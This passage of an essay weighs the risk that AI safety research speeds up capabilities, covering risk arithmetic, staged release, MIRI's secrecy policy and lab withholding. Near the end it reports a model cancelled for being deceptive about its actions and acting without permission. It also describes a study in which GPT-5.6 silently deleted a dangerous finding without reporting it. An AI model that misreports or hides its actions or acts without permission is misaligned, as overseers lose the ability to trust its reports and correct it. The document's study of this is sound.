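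The base rate is also uncertain. Its 95 percent interval ran from 11 to 32 percent, so the final risk could be anywhere from 2.4 to 8.5 percent even if the checks are independent.

### How much risk is acceptable

A funder could let a project go ahead as planned if

benefit to safety > risk × harm from a material externality.

If the harm would be five times the benefit, the project should go ahead only if the risk of harm is at most 20 percent, but if the harm would be half the benefit, it should go ahead even at 90 percent. Safety researchers disagree by more than a factor of ten about how harmful capability externalities are.

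*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 forum post, argues that safety researchers should need overwhelming evidence before they deliberately advance capabilities. One commenter replied that the discussion needed numbers, and offered a simple model of the accidental kind of acceleration:

cost of externalities as a share of safety research's value = *A* × *B* × *C*.

*A* is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which the commenter put at 1 to 10 percent. *B* is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, as a share of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly (10 percent). *C* is the harm from a month of faster capability progress divided by the benefit from a month of faster safety progress (10).

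If *A* is 10 percent, safety researchers would account for 0.10 × 0.10 × 12 = 0.12 months of a year of ordinary AI progress, or about four days. Weighted by 10, that is equivalent to losing 1.2 months of safety progress, or 10 percent of the 12 months that the same researchers produce.

| Assumption | *A* | *B* | *C* | Cost as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's low figure | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
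| Commenter's high figure | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capability researchers do | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| They speed them up ten times as much | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| Acceleration is ten times as harmful as the commenter thinks | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |

The commenter's own estimate was nearer 1 percent, partly because better chips and experience with products also bring advanced AI closer. The commenter added that avoiding whole topics would do more damage than spreading an equal cut across all safety work, because the remaining topics have diminishing returns. Paul Christiano, quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, likewise expects accidental gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress.

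The main disagreement is over *B*. The commenter thought many people in the field would put it near 100 percent, and closer to 1,000 percent for good alignment work, but none of these figures was measured.

Even if *B* is 10 percent on average, a few projects could account for nearly all of it. Suppose 99 of 100 safety projects have no effect on capabilities, and one speeds them up ten times as much as ordinary capability research. The average is still 10 percent, and with the commenter's high figure for *A*, the field's total harm is 10 percent of its benefit. But that one project does ten times as much harm as good. Preference training may have been such a project. The commenter's argument is therefore a good reason not to raise every estimate of harm across the field, but it does little to justify skipping checks on individual projects.

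The post also argues that small gains compound, so an early boost could bring dangerous AI much closer. Commenters pointed out that the "small" boost in its graph was roughly a doubling of capability. If capability doubles every 12 months, a one-off gain of 5 percent brings every later milestone forward by

12 × log₂(1.05) ≈ 0.8 months,

whether the gain comes early or late. Compounding matters more if the gain also makes the field grow faster, for instance by attracting investors. If the doubling time fell from 12 months to 11, a milestone five doublings away would arrive five months sooner. The post's authors think that chain-of-thought prompting had this kind of effect because it made models look more impressive.

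Faster progress now could also mean slower progress later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. One commenter gave an example in which speeding up AI by a year brings the final danger only half a year closer. If time near the end is twice as useful to safety researchers as time now, the half-year they get back makes up for the year they lost. But if they get back only 0.3 years, they lose the equivalent of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 years of present time. The commenter thought that faster progress was probably harmful overall by 2023, though less so than it seems.

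These disagreements determine how strictly a funder should act on its checks. If it stopped every project with a flag or a successful attack, it would stop 362 of the 1,000 projects in the earlier table and prevent 170 of the 200 material externalities. If all projects are equally valuable and all material externalities equally harmful, the funder would give up 36 percent of the benefit of safety research to prevent 85 percent of the harm. When the total harm is 10 percent of the total benefit, this policy prevents harm equal to only 8.5 percent of the benefit and is much worse than not checking at all. When the harm equals the benefit, the policy is well worth adopting. The policy breaks even when the harm is about 43 percent of the benefit. Funders and researchers also have options between stopping a project and letting it go ahead unchanged.

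### The options

| Option | What favours it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The risk is below the limit, and there is no cheap way to reduce it | Other people can build on any gain the checks missed |
| Redesign | The capability gain comes from a part that the safety result doesn't need | The new version needs its own checks |
| Delay | Somebody will use the time to prepare | A rival may publish first |
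| Share with a few | Other safety teams can use the result | Leaks become more likely |
| Withhold | The harm would be large, and rivals are far behind | Outsiders can't check the work or build on it |
| Stop | Doing the work causes harm even if nobody publishes it | The project produces no safety benefit |

Redesign should usually come first. The calibration team, for example, can drop its worked solutions and still learn whether its method improves calibration.

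Two recent findings in cryptography show when a delay is useful. They concern misuse rather than capability externalities, but the companies faced the same choice about publication. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Before publishing, the company had academics check the findings and shared them with government and industry, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

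In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. A delay makes sense because organisations can use the time to switch to newer encryption standards that don't have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A published training method that makes models better at reasoning has no similar fix. Delaying publication would help only if safety researchers made good use of the extra months, and the delay would end as soon as somebody else published the method.

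Sharing work with a few people can keep some of the benefit of publishing it. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* proposes a network across organisations whose members promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Its author acknowledges that spreading ideas less widely slows research. The network would also have to stay small, since every extra member makes a leak more likely.

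Withholding an idea works only if everyone who has it does the same. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* points out that one group can advance capabilities without asking the others. If ten teams discover a harmful method and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent. A team considering publication should therefore ask whether others have already decided against it.

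Stopping a project can be very hard once people are paid to work on it, especially if outsiders can't easily evaluate the work. A commenter made this point in *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum discussion, in reply to the argument that researchers who are unsure of a project's value should continue because stopping a programme is easier than starting one. A funder can avoid part of the difficulty of stopping by writing down, before it pays anyone, what result would end the project.

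Clear test results help too. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. But OpenAI did not cancel a line of research, and it said it expected its future models to be even more capable.

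### GPT-2 and staged release

The release of the language model GPT-2 is a well-documented example of a feared harm that did not clearly follow. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse the model, so it released successively larger versions over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

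Some of what OpenAI learned was reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for a medium version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest, so the last increase in size seemed to add little danger. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model.

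There are at least three explanations for this. The model may never have been very dangerous, the staged release may have prevented harm, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Others caught up easily, which weakens the second explanation. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the full model before its release. Two graduate students at Brown University also rebuilt it, although neither had a background in language modelling.

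The evidence can't show whether GPT-2 was a false alarm or a success for caution, so an assessor shouldn't record it as either. It does show that keeping a model back may gain only a few months.

Companies still stage releases. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Staging a release is easier with a model that runs on the company's own computers than with a research method, because the company can withdraw access to the model but not knowledge of a published method.

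### MIRI's policy of withholding by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, went much further. In 2018 it chose to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Nate Soares (2018) explained the reasons and listed the drawbacks in *2018 Update*.

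MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how AI systems pursue goals, and Soares thought nobody could predict what the resulting insights would lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so publishing it can't accelerate anything. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to discovering methods that recognise cats in photographs, even though it can't do so itself.

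The policy also let researchers develop an idea first and assess its risk only if someone wanted to publish it. Some had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out the capability implications. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats.

Withholding by default has a clear advantage in a field where people tend to underrate side effects, because work that nobody has assessed stays unpublished instead of being published, as it usually would be under ordinary academic habits. But Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, collaborate, get useful criticism and raise money. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

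Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the secret research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. He wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. He didn't mention secrecy, though it could have made flaws in the theory harder to spot by reducing outside criticism. Money doesn't seem to have been the problem, since MIRI had received more than $6 million that year and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser. Most of its other research was still secret by default. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its main focus.

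If the research was of little use, keeping it secret probably prevented little harm. But MIRI couldn't have known that in 2018, and outsiders still can't judge what the unpublished work might have led to. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether withholding research reduces risk, and somewhat better evidence that an organisation can withhold research for years if its funders are patient.

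### When secrecy is commercial

A company can use the same words as MIRI for very different reasons. *on closed door ai safety research* calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab keeps important safety work to itself for commercial gain. For instance, a lab may want to be known as the only safe one, or to avoid criticism for not using an expensive safety method it has discovered. The post's author thinks ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

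Accounts from OpenAI conflict. One researcher there said most of its research on existential risk gets published, while a former employee described pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without a solution.

The evidence of commercial motives is clearer at Google DeepMind, which reportedly holds some papers back for six months to protect its lead. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had also withheld work showing that its own models performed worse, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. There may be a safety reason to withhold some of the work on weaknesses, because the details could help an attacker. But a finding that Google's model scores badly on a test doesn't show anyone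 how to build a stronger one.

An outside reviewer can look for signs of whether a lab is withholding a method out of caution or for commercial advantage. A lab that withholds a method because it would accelerate AI should also be reluctant to train its own next model with it. It should be willing to let a reviewer read the method under a confidentiality agreement, and to say under what conditions it would publish. A lab that uses the method in its products and shows it to nobody may still slow its rivals, but it shouldn't get credit for giving up a capability gain.

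Companies could also share some of this work with each other. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research* notes that, from what is public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer.

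### Matching the effort to the stakes

A check is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. Suppose each project is worth 100 units to safety and a material externality does 500 units of harm. A project's benefit then exceeds its expected harm only if the risk of a material externality is below 20 percent.

For a flagged project, the trial would move the risk to 32 or 90 percent. Both are above the limit, so the funder should skip the trial and ask for a redesign. For an unflagged project, the risk would move to 5 or 48 percent, and the funder would proceed in one case and stop in the other. Without a trial, going ahead is worth

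100 − 0.086 × 500 ≈ 57 units on average.

With a trial, about 91 percent of unflagged projects go ahead, each worth 100 − 0.047 × 500 ≈ 76.5 units, and the rest stop. The average across all unflagged projects is about 70 units, so the trial is worth up to 13 units, or about an eighth of a project's 100-unit benefit.

A redesign that sacrifices little of the benefit can be better still. If the team could remove the risk entirely by giving up 20 units of safety benefit, it would keep 80 units and need no trial. The commenter's high figure for the whole field implies that an externality does 50 units of harm if a fifth of projects have one. At that level of harm, no result from either check would justify stopping, so the funder could skip both and save the cost.

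For most projects, a written prediction and a before-and-after test of the method are probably enough. A funder should pay for more when the method would be cheap to adopt, when it works on current large models, or when the team belongs to a company that could put the method straight into a product. It should also pay for more when the team's argument depends on an unchecked claim, such as that a rival is about to publish the same thing.

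### What to record

Decisions change the data that later assessors will use. If a funder stops every flagged project, the ones it completes will have a base rate of 60 out of 700, or about 9 percent. A later assessor might take that 9 percent as the starting point for a new project, then lower it again after a clean review and arrive at 3 percent. The true figure would still be 9, because the projects behind it had already passed a review. The record for each project should therefore include:

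- the team's original probability and any correction to it
- each reviewer's own probability
- the attackers' report
- the decision, the reason for it and the person who made it
- any redesign, described well enough that nobody later counts the original version as harmless
- the date when someone will check for side effects, and who will pay for the work.

The funder should keep records for rejected and withheld projects too. It could pay for small private tests of some of them, since otherwise it will never find out whether its reviewers were right to object.

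AI systems that do research may need a separate log of their work. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, gave models the role of a research agent that had made several discoveries, one of which could be dangerous. They told the models that their reports often leaked to the military, but not that any finding was dangerous. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports, and in 57 percent of runs it deleted the finding without reporting the deletion. Three other models rarely deleted the finding and always reported the deletion when they did. Leaving a dangerous result out of a report that may leak can be sensible, but deleting the result prevents a funder from learning from it. The agent should therefore save its work to a restricted log that it can't edit.

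When a method is withheld, Dr Ruiz can keep a sealed, dated description of it. If another team publishes the same method 14 months later, the funder learns that publication would have made it available 14 months sooner. If the authors predicted that a rival would publish within six months, she can score that prediction too.
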